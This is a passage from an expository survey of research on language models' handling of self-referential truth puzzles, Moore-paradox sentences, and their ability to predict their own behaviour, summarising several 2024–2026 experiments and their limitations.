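On average, the models gave this answer 31.0 percentage points more often for the circular puzzles than for the grounded twins. For Llama-3.2-11B alone, the difference could be due to chance. The models solved 32 per cent of the circular puzzles and 72 per cent of the grounded twins.

The greater difficulty of the circular puzzles cannot be the whole explanation. The constraint twins were even harder, with only 18 per cent answered correctly, yet the models rarely called them inconsistent. Their most common mistake on the twins was to answer UNDERDETERMINED. Bae concludes that when the models cannot settle a circular statement about truth, they treat it as contradictory.

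This habit gives the right answer for the liar paradox. The models answered INCONSISTENT for 64 per cent of circular puzzles with no solution, but also for 43 per cent of those with at least one solution. A correct verdict of "paradox" is therefore weak evidence that a model has found a contradiction.

### Whether the text is merely rare

Language models often do worse on unusual text, and people seldom write sentences like A to D, so unusual wording might explain the errors. To test this, Bae measured the average probability that each model assigned to the words and word fragments in each puzzle. In every model, the average was higher for every circular puzzle than for its grounded twin, presumably because the twins contain odd phrases such as "the constant TRUE". If unpredictable wording caused the errors, the models should have done worse on the twins.

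Bae also wrote 13 versions of each grounded puzzle with different names for the utterances, and matched each circular puzzle with the version whose predictability was closest. The models called the circular puzzles inconsistent 37.1 points more often than these controls. This adds little to the first comparison, because the closest version was the ordinary grounded twin in 159 of 171 cases. For Qwen3-VL-8B, most circular puzzles had no close match. In another test, Bae replaced the true and false utterances with registers that are on or off. The effect stayed about the same, so it does not depend on the word "true".

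These controls make rare wording an unlikely cause. They do not measure how often this kind of puzzle appears in training data, or what answer usually comes with it. Most texts in which sentences refer to each other's truth are probably about paradoxes, and a model could learn to treat all such sentences as paradoxical. That would explain the origin of the tendency, so it is compatible with Bae's conclusion.

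### Self-reference that settles

Bae also claims that self-reference causes these errors mainly when evaluation cannot settle it. The main puzzles cannot test this, because all the circular ones with a single solution are also ungrounded. A smaller set of English sentences includes this one:

"Both are the case: this very sentence is true; this very sentence is false."

The sentence is false because nothing can be both true and false, and false is its only consistent value. But Kripke's evaluation leaves it undefined. If "both are" is replaced with "at least one is", the sentence is true, but the evaluation still leaves it undefined. The models called such sentences inconsistent 23.4 points more often than self-referential sentences to which the evaluation assigns a truth value.

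Most of the difference came from the false sentences (37.5 points, compared with 9.4 for the true ones). But the false sentences assert a contradiction, and a model might confuse that with having no consistent truth value. Qwen3-VL-8B classified every liar and truth-teller correctly but called all eight of these false sentences inconsistent. The evidence that self-reference is otherwise harmless is therefore much weaker than the evidence from the main puzzles.

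Measurements inside the models fit the main result. Bae used simple arithmetic statements to find a direction in each model's internal activity that separates true from false, then took a reading along it at the end of each puzzle. Among the grounded twins, puzzles whose answer was TRUE scored higher than those whose answer was FALSE in 69 to 85 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model. For the circular puzzles, the figure was 44 to 51 per cent, which is about chance. Bae took these readings before the model started writing out its reasoning, so they cannot show what it works out later. Three other predictions about the models' internal activity failed.

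Individual answers were also unstable. When Bae reran 256 of the prompts one at a time instead of in batches, only 175 produced the same answer, although the average difference between circular and grounded puzzles remained. The experiment dates from October 2026, so other groups have had little time to repeat it. It did not include closed models or models specialised in reasoning, and Qwen3-VL-8B, the most accurate of the four models tested, rarely made the mistake. The strongest models of 2026 may therefore not share it.

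The results are also relevant to test design. In 2026, Bin Chen and colleagues introduced a paradox benchmark with ParaSuite, a project on improving models' reasoning through paradoxes. As Bae describes it, the benchmark tests whether models can identify and explain the contradiction in a paradox. A model that called every circular text contradictory could do well at identification without being able to tell a paradox from a solvable puzzle. Explaining the contradiction is harder, but a model may recall the explanation for a famous paradox. Puzzles about knights and knaves, like Smullyan's, include solvable cases, but all of them are circular, so a model's mistakes could come from either the circularity or the difficulty.

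### "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that"

Recall is easier to detect with Moore sentences, because models often write that they recognise them. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models of a newer generation, from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, plus Claude Haiku 5.5. They asked each model to imagine that a woman called Robin sincerely said, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that," and to answer whether this made sense. They used 200 statements like the one about the gate, each of which also had a harmless version ending "but that's okay" and a contradictory one ending "but it isn't".

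Overall, the models accepted the harmless version most often, the Moore sentence less often, and the contradictory version least often. People rank the three in the same order. When the models reasoned before answering, Qwen3.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected the Moore sentence, while K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 still accepted it about half the time.

Zheng and colleagues then checked whether the models had just memorised the form of words. Rewording the second half, or inserting other material before it, did not make any model family accept the sentence more often. But the models did respond to a change of situation. Suppose a teacher asks Robin to read a worksheet aloud and add a comment. Robin reads, "The side gate is closed", and adds, "but I don't believe that." She is no longer claiming that the gate is closed, so the oddity disappears. Acceptance rose by 53 points on average with reasoning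 and 40 without, compared with only 6 and 15 points for the harmless version. In the same classroom, acceptance of "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" rose little or not at all, since Robin is not reading "It's my turn" from the worksheet.

A model could reach these verdicts by working out what somebody in Robin's position would be willing to say. To test this, Zheng and colleagues described Robin's evidence and beliefs and asked each model what she would be likely to say. Separately, they told it what she had said and asked which situation she was likely to be in. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a skywalk is safe, but her feelings make her believe it is unsafe. All the Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and Haiku models except the smallest Qwen predicted that she would say it was unsafe and ruled out her saying the Moore sentence. Yet when told that she had said the Moore sentence, the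 same models chose this situation as one she was likely to be in.

Such mismatches became more common with reasoning. Depending on the family, models then accepted between 27 and 58 per cent of the situations in which they themselves said Robin would not have said the sentence. Their written reasoning suggests that they reached the verdict in another way. Qwen3.5 and Haiku named Moore in more than 89 per cent of their reasoning texts. When the models had no information about Robin's situation, in 70 per cent of the texts they cited the paradox, or the rule that sincere assertion implies belief, and rejected the sentence on that basis. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and do not derive it from what assertion requires of a speaker.

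There is strong evidence that the models know the literature, but the mismatch is weaker evidence that they cannot reason about speakers, because a person who hears a remark they would never make still looks for its most likely explanation. A model's written reasoning also may not reflect what produced its answer, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. And the models were judging Robin's beliefs, not their own, so the experiment does not test whether a model can avoid the unstable beliefs about itself that trouble an anti-expert.

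### Models that predict their own answers

The puzzle about A to D does not ask a model about itself either, so errors on it do not show how well a model judges its own reliability. Asking a model what it would do and then seeing what it does is more informative. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a school arithmetic problem, and both correctly answered 623. Adding a short misleading statement changed the answer to 622 in nine of ten runs for GPT-5.5 and in all ten for Gemini. When asked whether the addition would change their answer, both models answered no. In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92 per cent probability that its code for a task would use at least one of a list of built-in functions, but only one of five samples did.

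In these tests, the model predicts its behaviour in one run and answers in another. It does not see the prediction before it answers, so it cannot make the prediction wrong in the way the red-and-green box does. There is always a correct prediction, so the only difficulty is finding it.

Accuracy alone can be misleading. If a model changes its answer in only 5 per cent of cases, it can score 95 per cent by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore compare each model with a simple rule based only on how often each outcome occurs. Current models predict their own behaviour better than this rule does, but far from perfectly, and more capable models are not consistently better at it. Training that rewarded correct self-predictions improved the overall scores of three families of open models.

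A model might predict itself well just from general information about how language models behave. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) therefore sets a stricter standard. A model with privileged access to its internal state should report on that state better than another model with the same outside information.

Felix Binder and colleagues reported such an advantage in 2024, using models now several generations old. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second model on the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model predicted it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that the first model could have done this by internally working out its reply and then reading off the property it was asked about.

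Song and colleagues replied in 2025 that models generally predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and that a model is most similar to itself. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Song and colleagues found no further advantage for self-prediction after accounting for similarity. They also had models judge whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities for the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

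Ordinary training can also produce correct self-predictions as a by-product. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to 500 questions with arbitrarily chosen words. The model became better at answering "What will my first word likely be?" without being trained in self-prediction. The paper's explanation is that the model had linked each word to its question, and could use that link to predict its reply as well as to give it.

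More recent comparisons mostly count against privileged access. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how often they would behave in certain ways. When they could read a record of their earlier behaviour, their predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with what they did, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Claude Sonnet 4, an outside model, made better use of the same records and reached 0.28. Seeing the exact test questions raised the models' own correlation only to 0.24.

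Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for the causes of mistakes that models make in ordinary conversations. Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then trained models to predict whether such an edit would change their own behaviour, and the models improved, even on new kinds of prompts. But for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, training on another model's behaviour worked as well as training on their own. Zeng and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for a model predicting itself, so the improvement may come from general knowledge about how models respond to prompts.

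*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports evidence on the other side. It measures how much a model's explanation of an answer helps someone predict what the model will do in related cases. Models' own explanations helped more than explanations of the same answers by models from other families, even stronger ones. Some models might have gained this advantage from access to their own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models had it too, and they produce no written reasoning. Song and colleagues' objection still applies, however. Every outside explainer came from a different family, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of special access from that of similarity. A closely related model might have explained the answers just as well without any access to the first model's internal workings.
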